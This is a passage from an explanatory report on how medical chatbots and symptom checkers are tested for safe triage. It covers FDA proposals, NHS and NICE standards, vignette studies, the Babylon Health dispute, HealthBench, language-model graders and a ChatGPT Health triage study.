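The last element, *agentic competencies*, applies to software that carries out multi-step tasks. The FDA would test whether the software plans within its safety limits, detects errors returned by other systems, and stops for a human before doing something irreversible. A booking chatbot might tell a patient that an appointment is confirmed when the hospital's system has rejected it, or cancel the old appointment before securing the new one.

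A chatbot that only gives information would still need the emergency tests, but it could reasonably skip the agentic tests, and the dosing tests too if it reliably refuses to give doses.

### Rules for a fair test

The FDA would evaluate the finished product "and not the foundation model standing alone", according to the passage that Eglovitch quotes. A foundation model is the large general model that a company builds its product on. The company adds instructions, sources to search, safety filters and a user interface, and each can change the answers. For example, a fixed rule for messages that mention chest pain can make the product safer than its model, but a badly written instruction to keep replies short may remove an important warning. A supplier that quotes its foundation model's score on a medical exam is therefore not reporting a test of the product that the public will use.

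Testers should also set their methods and acceptance criteria, the minimum results needed for launch, before they begin. Otherwise a supplier can wait for the results and pick whichever figure looks best. For example, the supplier of a tool with 50% sensitivity and 99% specificity would probably advertise the specificity.

Grading needs similar protection. The FDA's principles call for scoring rules that follow clinical guidelines or have expert support, and for graders who are independent of both the product's maker and the developer of the underlying model. Another language model may do the grading under the same conditions. This would make large tests much cheaper, but two models can miss the same errors even if different companies built them, so human experts should still check a sample. Innolitics recommends such a check, although it sells automated grading and would benefit if the method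 were accepted.

The FDA lists known weaknesses of published test sets. The questions may have been in a model's training data, scores may be too close to the maximum to distinguish good products from mediocre ones, and the cases may not resemble those of the people who will use the tool. A health service could write its own cases and keep them secret. Innolitics says the FDA is considering shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare products directly, but these are useful only while their questions stay out of the training data.

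### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Good results on prepared cases may not carry over to patients, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. It describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure.

1. In a **retrospective evaluation**, testers run the product on inputs from real patients in the past. A service might use last winter's online requests to GP practices. This is quick and harms nobody, but the records contain only what patients wrote or what staff asked them. If the chatbot would have asked a different question, nobody knows the answer.
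2. **Shadow deployment** means running the product on current cases while hiding its output from patients and staff. It suits a tool that reads a completed form. A chatbot that asks its own questions can't stay completely hidden, though a service could let patients answer them, withhold the advice and have staff handle every case in the usual way.
3. In **standardised patient interactions**, trained actors play patients. They can hold back a symptom until the chatbot asks about it, which shows how well it gathers information, and they can present the same emergency many times. But an actor has learned the case from a script, while a real patient may not know which symptom is important.
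4. For **clinician adjudication**, clinicians judge real cases, either with or without knowledge of the product's answer. Hiding the answer is safer, because a doctor who has just read "self-care" may be inclined to agree with it.
5. A **prospective study** enrols people first and then follows them. In its strongest form, a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who uses the product and who gets the usual service, so that differences in outcome are likely to come from the product.

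Only a prospective study shows what people do after reading the chatbot's advice and what then happens to them. The FDA said that such a study might not be necessary in every case, and that seems right for a tool that explains vaccination schedules. A chatbot that advises people whether to go to A&E or stay at home needs much stronger evidence. The FDA has not said how much stronger, and the Chamber asked it for examples of when shadow evidence would be enough.

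### The comparison with licensing doctors

This two-stage programme imitates the training of doctors, who pass exams and then practise under supervision. Examiners test a medical student on a sample of cases and infer that the student can cope with the rest. The FDA reasons that evaluating software with open-ended inputs requires the same kind of inference.

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) proposed licensing generative AI much as US states license clinicians. Under their plan, summarised in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a system would take national exams and then complete a supervised pilot, or "residency", at an accredited health system. Its licence would state what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. The AI system would retake the exams every year, and a board could suspend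 it after complaints. The FDA has borrowed the exams and supervised practice, but it describes clinicians' credentials only as a high-level inspiration and has not proposed a licence.

The best objection is that an exam designed for people may not measure the same thing in a language model. Alaa and colleagues argue this in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025). Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A student who can answer a written question about heart attacks almost certainly understands a frightened man who says that an elephant is sitting on his chest. Examiners need not check this because the two abilities occur together in people, but they may not in a language model, so a model's high mark supports a much narrower conclusion. Alaa and colleagues attribute the popularity of licensing exams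 as tests to a tendency to think of the models as people, and report that 60% of studies used public benchmarks built from medical exams.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a review of 56 medical benchmarks, found that 45% did not address how their scores relate to clinical performance. Alaa and colleagues want hospitals to test that relationship for each benchmark. Until someone has done so for triage, a high benchmark score is a poor reason to skip tests with patients.

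The objection is weaker against the FDA's programme as a whole. Most of the ten elements test specific behaviour, including how a model handles rewording and long conversations, where it is likely to differ from a student, and the clinical stage is meant to catch problems that the exam misses. The Chamber also wants tests of specific tasks instead of general "competency", and its examples, such as gathering information and recognising when to escalate, are already close to the FDA's elements.

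The comparison also fails on responsibility. A doctor who makes a fatal mistake can lose their licence and livelihood. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and institution liable for higher-risk uses and, for lower-risk uses, shift liability to developers as systems gain autonomy. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) noted that it is unclear how the FDA's approach would fit with such questions of liability. A government would have to answer these questions before launching a triage chatbot with no clinician involved.

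### What public buyers in England must check

England has requirements in force today from three sources. They matter most for a chatbot that only directs people to care and so probably falls outside British device law.

NICE last updated its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The framework sorts products into three tiers. Tier A covers systems that save staff time or money without directly affecting anyone's health, which would include most booking tools. Tier B covers products that inform people or help them look after themselves, such as a general information chatbot. Tier C covers products that diagnose, treat or guide decisions about care, including those that give triage advice.

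NICE expects the most evidence for tier C products. A company should show that its product is effective, provide evidence from real use and agree a plan for measuring performance over time. The evidence has to support the benefits the company claims, so a company that claims shorter phone queues could offer a good study of phone queues. A buyer who wants to know about missed emergencies has to ask for evidence about them.

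NICE states that the framework is not mandatory for buyers, and that the next update should follow the MHRA's reform of its rules on software and AI. For now, buyers who use it apply standards from 2022 to products that can answer the same question differently each time.

The clinical safety standards, by contrast, are compulsory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHS England review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* explains that DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the product. Each organisation must assess the clinical risks, keep records and name a clinical safety officer, a clinician who takes responsibility for the work.

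Two documents do most of that work. The hazard log lists the ways in which the product could hurt someone, with the causes, the controls and the risk that remains. The safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the product is safe enough for its planned use. An entry in a chatbot's log might run as follows:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The chatbot tells someone having a heart attack to see a GP next week |
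| Possible causes | The user writes "tightness" instead of "pain"; the model loses track of an early message |
| Effect | Late treatment, possibly death |
| Controls | A fixed rule that reacts to chest symptoms; the emergency number on every screen |
| Evidence that the controls work | Test results for many descriptions of heart attacks |
| Remaining risk | Severity: catastrophic. Likelihood: very low |

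The last row shows that a careful process can leave the main question open. "Very low" might mean missing one emergency in a thousand or one in fifty. If a national chatbot handled a million symptom conversations a year and 1% were emergencies, missing one in fifty would mean missing 200 people. The log is only as reliable as the test results behind that phrase, and the standards leave the organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

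A separate standard for the adopter is useful because some hazards come from how a service uses a product. For example, a manufacturer may assume that staff read every summary within an hour. If a practice reads them at the end of the day instead, only the practice can record the delay in its log.

NHS England is reviewing both standards. Its consultation closed on September 11, 2026, according to the entry for DCB0129 in NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. One topic was whether to classify products by risk and apply the standards in tiers. A tiered system could set stricter requirements for a triage chatbot than for an appointment reminder. The current versions apply until NHS England publishes new ones.

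The third requirement is the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), a form that suppliers complete and buyers review. It covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, links with other systems and ease of use. NHS England's *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* calls the form essential for companies that want the NHS to use their products, although it is not a legal requirement, and describes its standards as a minimum baseline. For clinical safety, the form relies largely on documents the manufacturer has prepared under DCB0129, so it lets the buyer read the safety case but adds no new test of the chatbot's advice.

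A new version of the form replaced the old one on April 6, 2026. It has 25% fewer questions, and NHS England says in *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* that it wanted the process to be "simpler and less demanding" for industry and NHS bodies. Many of the removed questions overlapped with other checks. The clinical safety officer no longer has to take NHS Digital's training course, according to HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create "simpler, more trusted pathway"* (2026). That may save time without reducing safety, but buyers will have to rely more on their own judgement of whether the officer is competent to assess a language model.

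### Who sets the pass mark

Neither the FDA's discussion paper nor any of these English requirements sets a numerical pass mark for medical advice. The two safety standards prescribe a process, the NHS uses its form to check that the supplier has followed it, and NICE describes the kinds of evidence that a buyer should expect. A supplier could satisfy all of them without publishing its chatbot's sensitivity.

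The FDA comes closest to setting a pass mark by suggesting a human benchmark. A maker might test whether its product does at least as well on the same task as the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or as "a median clinician in practice". The panel can be a much higher standard, because it may spot nearly every emergency when it takes its time over a written case, while the median doctor misses some on a busy morning. A chatbot that only had to match the median doctor could miss as many emergencies and still pass.

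It is also unclear whose performance a chatbot should be compared with. The FDA asked whether the comparison should be with generalists or specialists, and suggested that where a clinician works with the product, the test should measure the two together. A public chatbot might replace a GP, a nurse on a telephone line, a receptionist or a search engine, and each would set a different standard. Whichever comparator the service chooses has to be tested on the same cases as the chatbot, and few suppliers will do this unless a buyer insists.

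Device makers normally derive acceptance criteria from a specification of what the product must do. Lenz noted that the FDA did not explain how to write such a specification for software whose outputs vary. She thought this question should arguably have come before any discussion of risk and testing.

In England, the adopting organisation must already decide under DCB0160 whether the remaining risk is acceptable before patients use the product. The organisation's safety case is therefore a natural place to state the missing limit on the share of emergencies that the chatbot may under-triage, and how many emergency cases testers must use to check it.

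## What symptom-checker studies measured with written cases

Researchers measured the errors of symptom checkers, mostly without patients, years before the public had language models. They gave the tools vignettes, which are short written cases with an agreed correct answer, and compared the tools' advice with that answer. The first stage of the FDA's proposed testing uses the same method on a larger scale, so the method's faults still matter to anyone setting an acceptance criterion.

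### How a vignette test works

Hannah Semigran and colleagues studied 23 free symptom checkers and published the results in the BMJ in July 2015. Most later studies copied their procedure, according to Kopka and Feufel's *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (2026).

These studies start with a set of written cases. Semigran's team took 45 from existing medical sources, including teaching materials for health professionals. In 15 cases the patient needed emergency care, in 15 the patient needed a doctor less urgently, and in 15 the patient needed only self-care. One case describes a 67-year-old woman with chronic lung disease who has had three days of worsening breathlessness, a cough with green phlegm and a slight fever.

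Next, someone sets the reference standard. In Semigran's study two physicians rated each case independently and then discussed the ones on which they disagreed.

A tester then types each case into each tool. Semigran's team used a researcher with no other connection to the work for this. If the tool asks about something the case doesn't cover, such as whether the woman's ankles are swollen, the tester has to guess, skip the question or answer "not sure".

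Finally, the team scores the advice. Tools use different scales, so the team sorts every recommendation into three levels: emergency, non-emergency and self-care. Triage accuracy is the share of cases in which the tool's level matches the physicians'. The sorting can change the result, because researchers disagree on, for example, whether advice to visit an urgent care clinic counts as emergency care.

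### What the tools scored in 2015

Only 15 of the 23 tools gave triage advice, and they chose the right level 57% of the time. Wallace, Chan and colleagues (2022) reported in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* that the tools got 80% of emergencies and 55% of non-emergencies right. Rapaport reported in *Online symptom-checkers are often wrong* that they got 33% of self-care cases right. The best tool scored 78% overall and the worst 33%, so the average was a poor guide to any particular product.

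The tools were weaker at diagnosis, listing the correct condition first in 34% of cases and somewhere in their top 20 in 58%, according to I.M. Matters (2015), a publication of the American College of Physicians. The review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* reports that Semigran's team later gave 43 vignettes to physicians, who put the correct diagnosis first 72.1% of the time.

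### What had changed by 2020

In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022), Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues ran the same 45 cases through 22 tools in the second half of 2020. Many tools did not accept every case, so the team collected 796 of a possible 990 triage evaluations. The median tool's triage was correct 55.8% of the time, compared with 59.1% in 2015.

Overall accuracy had barely moved, but the kind of error had. The table covers the tools in each sample that could recommend all three levels of care:

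| Advice given | 2015 (11 tools) | 2020 (17 tools) |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergency cases** | | |
| Emergency care (correct) | 79% | 57% |
| Non-emergency care | 17% | 40% |
| Self-care | 4% | 3% |
| **Non-emergency cases** | | |
| Emergency care | 32% | 13% |
| Non-emergency care (correct) | 58% | 72% |
| Self-care | 10% | 16% |
| **Self-care cases** | | |
| Emergency care | 18% | 3% |
| Non-emergency care | 36% | 51% |
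| Self-care (correct) | 46% | 46% |

The 2015 figure for self-care is higher here than Rapaport's 33% because the table leaves out four tools that never recommended self-care.

In 2015, symptom checkers over-triaged almost three times as often as they under-triaged. By 2020, the two errors were about equally common. Across all tools that gave triage advice, median sensitivity for emergencies fell from 85.7% to 51.9%, while specificity rose from 82.1% to 93.3%. But the share of emergencies sent to self-care did not grow. Most patients in the missed emergencies would still have seen a doctor, though perhaps too late.

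The decline may reflect makers' efforts to avoid unnecessary visits, as Pairon, Philips and Verhoeven (2023) suggest in *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers*. Changes in the set of tools could also explain part of it, since Schmieding and colleagues could find only eight of the 15 tools from 2015. They also changed one scoring rule, but this affected only three tools, two of which are not in the table. A separate Australian study by Hill and colleagues, also from 2020, found a median sensitivity of 61.5%, so the decline probably isn't just a result of how one team tested the tools.

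Laypeople had judged the same 45 cases without any tool. The median person recognised 73.3% of the emergencies, well above the median tool in 2020. Only four of the 22 tools beat that person on accuracy, sensitivity and specificity for emergencies, and none did so for both the emergency decision and the decision whether to seek care at all. Judging a stranger's written case is easier than judging one's own chest pain, but the comparison still raises doubts about a product meant for people who can't judge for themselves.

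The study is also relevant to suppliers who offer diagnostic scores as evidence of safe triage. When a tool's first diagnosis was correct, its triage advice was still wrong 38% of the time in both the 2015 and 2020 data.

### What the reviews add

Wallace and colleagues found ten studies, six of which measured triage. Average accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 90.1%, but the 90.1% came from one study of eight tools, and the next highest result was 66.7%. The worst of those eight tools scored 80%, higher than the best tool in Semigran's study, although the two studies had some tools in common. The gap seems more likely to come from differences in the cases or the scoring than from a large improvement in the tools.

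The lowest figure comes from a study of emergency department records. It treated most of the cases as emergencies because the patients had gone to an emergency department. *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers* (Riboli-Sasco, El-Osta and colleagues, 2023) criticises this. Many people go to emergency departments with problems that could wait. Without these two studies, the range is 49% to about 67%.

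Riboli-Sasco and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and judged triage accuracy suboptimal in nine of the 13 that measured it. Every study had at least one area with an unclear risk of bias, and the designs differed too much to calculate a combined figure. The effect of urgency on accuracy is also inconsistent. The tools Semigran tested did best on emergencies, but in a study of eye conditions included by Wallace and colleagues, WebMD was right on 39% of emergencies and 88% of non-urgent cases. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a tool is for a particular group of conditions.

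### The dispute over Babylon's own test

Babylon Health, a British company, supplied the technology for an NHS 111 triage app in 2017. In June 2018 it announced that its newer system could give health advice "on par with doctors". The system, which was not a language model, estimated the probability of each disease from the symptoms, weighed the harm each possible triage decision might do, and applied fixed rules to red flags.

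In *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018), Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, most of whom worked for Babylon, compared the company's system with GPs. Outside doctors wrote 100 vignettes, all on conditions the system covered. GPs, some of them Babylon employees, played the patients, and the system and seven other GPs each took a history from them. An outside judge set a range of acceptable triage advice for each case. Advice was "safe" if it was at least as urgent as the least urgent advice in the range, and "appropriate" if it fell within the range. The system's advice was safe in 97.0% of cases, compared with an average of 93.1% for the doctors, and appropriate in 90.0%, compared with 90.5% for the doctors.

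Babylon also said that its system had scored 81% on questions from the trainee GP exam, which had an average pass mark of 72%. The paper reports 13 correct answers out of 15 on one part of the exam and 27 out of 36 on another, and 81% matches the average of those two percentages. An answer counted as correct if the right condition was among the system's top three. Coiera (2018), in *Paper Review*, noted that the press had compared this score with the results of human candidates, who presumably had to name the right condition.

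Coiera, a professor of medical informatics, also objected that the study tested the system only on subjects it covered and included no statistical tests. He noted that one GP, Doctor B, saw more cases than the others and did much worse at diagnosis. The remaining doctors beat the system on every diagnostic measure. The triage result depends less on Doctor B, since leaving out that GP raises the doctors' average for safety only to 93.7%, still below the system's 97.0%.

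But that 97.0% depended on who set the acceptable ranges. When three of Babylon's own GPs set them instead, the system's safety score fell to between 81% and 90%. The doctors' scores also fell, and the system's remained slightly higher.

In November 2018 Fraser, Coiera and Wong criticised Babylon's study in the Lancet, in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*. They objected that doctors had entered the data, when the real users would be laypeople. They wrote that the study gave no convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors in a realistic situation, and that the system might do "significantly worse", according to Digital Health's *Review says Babylon’s AI claims lack ‘convincing evidence’* (2018). They wanted evaluation guidelines to become the basis of regulation, because companies otherwise had little incentive to support independent tests, as Postelnicu reported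 in *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam*. Fraser had helped Wired UK test several symptom checkers in 2017, and Babylon's came last at identifying common illnesses, according to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot*.

Babylon replied that the study was a pilot and that the company had never meant to claim superiority in natural settings. The paper does say that larger real-world studies were necessary, but someone who had heard only "on par with doctors" and "81%" would not have known that.

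These criticisms show that the study could not settle whether the system was dangerous, largely because the company had too much influence over the cases, the actors and some of the judges. This problem is fixable. *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy* describes using separate groups of outside GPs to write, enter and classify the cases for a test of a reproductive health tool.

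### Textbook patients

Independent studies have problems too, including how their cases are written. Clinicians usually write the cases already knowing the diagnosis, and they include details that a patient at home would not have. One of Semigran's cases, about a man with a swollen eyelid, includes the findings of a physical examination.

Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, instead took their cases from two weeks of real people's posts on r/AskDocs, a forum where the public puts medical questions to doctors. They drew posts at random until they had 45 that matched the mix of symptoms people enter into a symptom checker, and left the wording almost untouched. Twelve tools averaged 67.8% on these cases, compared with 48.9% on Semigran's. NHS 111 rose from eighth to joint first in the ranking, and Drugs.com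 fell from first to seventh.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the new cases. The results on the old cases came from 2020 and those on the new ones from 2023 and 2024, so makers had time to update their tools. Two testers entered each new case, and a tool got full credit if either received the right answer, whereas the 2020 study had a single tester. The top four tools were also within about one point of each other.

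A more serious problem for a launch decision is that, judging by the published percentages, the realistic mix seems to have included only two emergencies among the 45 cases. A health service would therefore need a second set made up of emergencies. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* combines a realistic mix with coverage of emergencies. It builds cases from contacts with Germany's on-call medical service, weights each by the number of patients it represents, and makes sure that rare emergencies are included. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tests hard cases, using reports of incidents in which triage had gone wrong.

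Kopka and Feufel also suggest using statistical criteria to remove some cases, such as those on which the generally better tools do no better than the rest. Evaluators may also drop cases that every tool gets wrong, though they can keep them if physicians can solve them. A safety test should keep these cases, because a health service most needs to know about the emergencies that every tool misses.

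### Published answers

Semigran's cases have been public since 2015, and other researchers have reused them. Hill and colleagues adapted 30 of them for their 48 vignettes. *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* (Ceney, Tolond and colleagues, 2021) used 44 in a set of 50. Developers could have tuned their tools to the same cases.

Schmieding and colleagues suspected that developers were training their tools on the published answers, because diagnosis had improved. The median tool put the right condition first in 45.5% of cases in 2020, up from 35.5% in 2015. Hill and colleagues, who included new cases, found only 34.3% in 2020. The lower figure fits the suspicion, but the two studies also tested different tools. Triage accuracy did not improve, which would be odd if developers were training on the published answers.

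Kopka and colleagues also favour new cases with unpublished solutions, partly because a language model may find published ones through a web search. However, outsiders can't check a secret test. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers* put its whole set of cases online so that others could reproduce the results. A health service could publish each set after using it and write a new one for the next test. None of these studies compared the same tools on matched public and secret cases, so they don't show whether secrecy would change the tools' ranking.

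### Doctors who disagree

A vignette test treats the reference standard as correct, but clinicians often disagree about urgency. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) cites a Belgian study of an out-of-hours telephone service in which GPs and nurses agreed on 77% of contacts, and another study in which nurses underestimated the urgency for 19% of patients. Some of its authors worked for companies that sell digital triage. If one clinician writes the answer key, some of the errors attributed to a tool will be the clinician's mistakes.

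Kopka and Feufel recommend two panels of physicians, which rate the cases separately and then discuss their differences until they agree. Ceney and colleagues compared the advice with national guidelines. Babylon accepted a range of answers, which is reasonable when a case is borderline, but a wide range makes the test easier to pass.

The choice of judge can reverse a comparison. One of Babylon's GPs rated the system's triage as appropriate in 74.0% of cases and the doctors' in 83.5%. Another, rating the same advice, put the system ahead by 75.0% to 71.5%.

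### Cases that a tool turns away

Some tools accept only adults or cannot handle certain complaints. Schmieding and colleagues left the cases a tool could not handle out of its score, and Babylon dropped 15 of Semigran's 45 cases, including those about children and skin conditions. Babylon defended this by pointing out that Semigran's team had also given each tool only the relevant cases. Coiera objected that the doctors were not likewise allowed to skip the cases they were bad at.

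Suppose one tool accepts 30 of 45 cases and gets 24 right, while another accepts all 45 and gets 33 right. The first tool's developer can advertise 80% accuracy and the second's only 73%, but the first tool gave correct advice in just 53% of all 45 cases.

Kopka and colleagues report how many cases each tool answered and calculate a Capability Comparison Score, which gives more weight to cases that most tools get wrong. They used the score for both of their rankings, so their study doesn't show how much the score changes the order. The score also doesn't account for urgency, so it can't replace a count of missed emergencies. A public service would do better to report refusals separately for each level of urgency. Telling a parent "I can't assess children, call this number" is much safer than giving a wrong answer, but the service still has to handle the call.

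### The person at the keyboard

The tester's influence on the results is easy to overlook. A doctor who enters a written case can guess what its author had in mind and knows which symptom to mention first. Testers without medical training don't have that advantage, but they also differ from one another.

Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, measured how much a symptom checker's advice varies with the person entering the case. Several of them worked for Healthily, whose tool they tested. Groups of three testers without medical training entered 114 cases. When the testers could interpret the cases freely, all three received the same triage advice in 42% of cases. When the team told them which main complaint to enter and to reject any symptom that the case did not mention, the figure rose to 64%.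 Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.51 to 0.71.

Even under the strict rules, the tool's diagnostic accuracy ranged from 43.9% with one tester to 57.0% with another. That 13-point gap is nearly as wide as the one between the lower and upper quartiles of the tools that Schmieding and colleagues tested, so a change of tester could easily change how tools rank. At Imperial College London, Austen El-Osta's team tested three tools with 139 vignettes in 2,774 simulated consultations, partly to study the same problem. The team concluded in *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance of online symptom checkers?* that vignettes help developers but are not ideal for comparing products.

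Kopka and Feufel recommend at least two testers, a written protocol and a majority vote on the advice. Two testers who disagree have no majority, so three is the practical minimum. The published result should also include how often the testers disagreed, since giving different advice for the same case is itself a fault in the tool.

Strict instructions for entering written cases make the test of the tool fairer but less like real use, where patients add symptoms, forget others and misread questions. For this reason, Kopka and Feufel treat written cases as a preliminary test, to be followed by studies in which laypeople use the tool themselves and then by a clinical trial.

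## How language models are tested on health advice

A symptom checker ends with one of a few fixed recommendations, which a tester can mark right or wrong. A language model's reply is harder to mark because it may combine an explanation, questions and an instruction to go to hospital if symptoms get worse. Testers have to identify the recommendation in such a reply before they can mark it, and researchers increasingly use another language model for this step.

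Researchers score a model's replies against a list of criteria, ask it for triage advice on written cases, or have a second language model play a patient who consults it. Some combine these methods in a single framework.

### Conversations scored against a rubric

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench. Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model under test writes the next reply. A language model generated most of the conversations from situations that physicians had listed. Physicians then wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good reply should or should not contain. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total.

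*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an AI grader decides whether the reply meets it. A conversation's score is the points earned divided by the positive points available. The model's overall score is the average across conversations, with anything below zero counted as zero.

Suppose a user writes that his chest has felt tight and his jaw has ached since lunch, and asks whether it is heartburn. An invented rubric and the marks for one reply might look like this:

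| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 10 | No | 0 |
| Explains that the symptoms can come from the heart | 7 | Yes | 7 |
| Asks about breathlessness, sweating and past heart disease | 6 | Yes | 6 |
| Describes what heartburn usually feels like | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Uses plain, calm language | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Suggests taking an antacid and waiting until morning | −8 | Yes | −8 |

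The reply earns 12 of 30 available points, or 40%, even though it could kill the user. It would have earned 20 points, or 67%, if the physicians had not listed the antacid. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) objects that HealthBench's rubric penalises only the bad advice that a physician wrote down in advance, while there are countless ways to give bad advice.

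Averaging scores across conversations hides the danger further. If the same model scores 70% on each of 99 other conversations, its average is 69.7%. A second model that handles the chest pain conversation perfectly but scores 69% on each of the others averages 69.3%, so the dangerous model ranks higher.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, calls this kind of scoring compensatory, because good points offset bad ones, and uses thresholds instead. *GAPS* (2025) adds that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for weighting one criterion more than another. A health service could avoid part of the problem by asking for results on individual criteria. HealthBench has a subset of 3,671 conversations with 34 criteria that several physicians validated, including criteria on emergency referral. A buyer would learn much more from the share of emergencies in which a model met those emergency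 criteria than from its overall score.

A high score on HealthBench shows that a model's replies usually contain what physicians wanted to see, but it doesn't measure how often the model under-triages patients. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third below the average, and that models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context.

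The models have improved since then, at least by OpenAI's measurements. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users of ChatGPT get, above the physicians' replies. The panel also found that the model was less likely than the physicians to miss red flags or fail to refer people to care. The results are impressive, but OpenAI designed the comparison and did not publish a count of missed emergencies with it.

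OpenAI has also released a successor, HealthBench Professional, with 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations. *MDIA* (2026) warns of a possible conflict of interest when a company that sells models also releases the benchmark. A public health service also has reason to give this version less weight because the service's users are not clinicians.

Outsiders can apply HealthBench's rubrics to finished products as well as to models on their own. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results.

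### Language models as graders

Marking thousands of replies against a dozen criteria each would take physicians months, so HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 as the grader. OpenAI measured how closely GPT-4.1's grades matched physicians' using macro-F1, on which 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes as close to the agreement between physicians. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the grader matched or exceeded average physician agreement in five of HealthBench's seven themes.

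That is a fair defence of AI grading, but it also shows how much physicians disagree. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians marked the same replies to 78 cases. Their scores for a case differed by an average of 23.5 points out of 100. A difference of two or three points between models is small by comparison, although averaging over many cases cancels some of the noise.

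Changing the grader can affect the results more than changing the model. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Google's Gemma-4-31B to grade an OpenAI model and compared the results with those OpenAI had published. Gemma's scores were 6.4 points lower on the physician-validated criteria, but it was more lenient on the criteria written for individual conversations, so no single correction could make the two sets of scores comparable. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites another test in which changing the grader shifted pass rates by 9 to 22 percentage points for three of four models.

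Graders agree more closely with physicians when they answer narrow questions. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a language model judged replies without a rubric, and its scores correlated at only 0.26 with physicians' scores. It marked too generously and was insensitive to safety hazards. A grader that checked specific criteria reached a correlation of 0.54.

A grader may also make the same errors as the tested model, such as judging that a wheezing patient can wait if they can still speak in full sentences. When the grader and a tested model come from the same developer, *JHealthBench-L* also reports that model's rank under a second grader. This can reveal favouritism but not a mistake that both graders make, so clinicians still need to check a sample of the grades.

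### The ChatGPT Health study

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) is the most widely reported triage test of a language model. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health feature, on January 7, 2026, and the team tested it through the public website from January 9 to 11.

The researchers wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. They produced 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, adding a remark such as a friend's reassurance, or adding an obstacle to getting care, for a total of 960 prompts. Three physicians on the team used clinical guidelines to set the correct advice: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency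 department now. Half of the 60 versions had only one correct level, and the team called these clear cases.

ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of its answers to clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of its answers to clear home-care cases. It did much better on cases of intermediate urgency, with 93.0% of answers correct when the patient needed a doctor within weeks and 76.9% when the patient needed one within 24 to 48 hours.

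The first figure, 51.6%, represents 33 of 64 answers, all from only four vignettes about a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In all 33, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours rather than staying at home. The team also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta) and found no under-triage in 128 answers. Across all six conditions, the rate would be 17%. The study is good evidence that the chatbot could miss a developing emergency, but 51.6% is not an estimate of how often it missed emergencies in general.

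The over-triage was mild. Most of these answers recommended a scheduled visit to a doctor, and none sent the patient to an emergency department. But the over-triage rate was 95.3% for vignettes with only symptoms and history, compared with 34.4% for those that included test results. People at home rarely have blood test results, so the higher figure is more relevant to a public chatbot.

In borderline cases, remarks from friends or family also had an effect, raising the share of answers with changed advice from 3.3% to 13.3%. Race and sex made no significant difference, though the study was too small to rule out a meaningful one. The chatbot's banner for a suicide crisis line appeared inconsistently. For a man who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 answers when the prompt gave only his symptoms and history, but in none when the prompt added normal test results.

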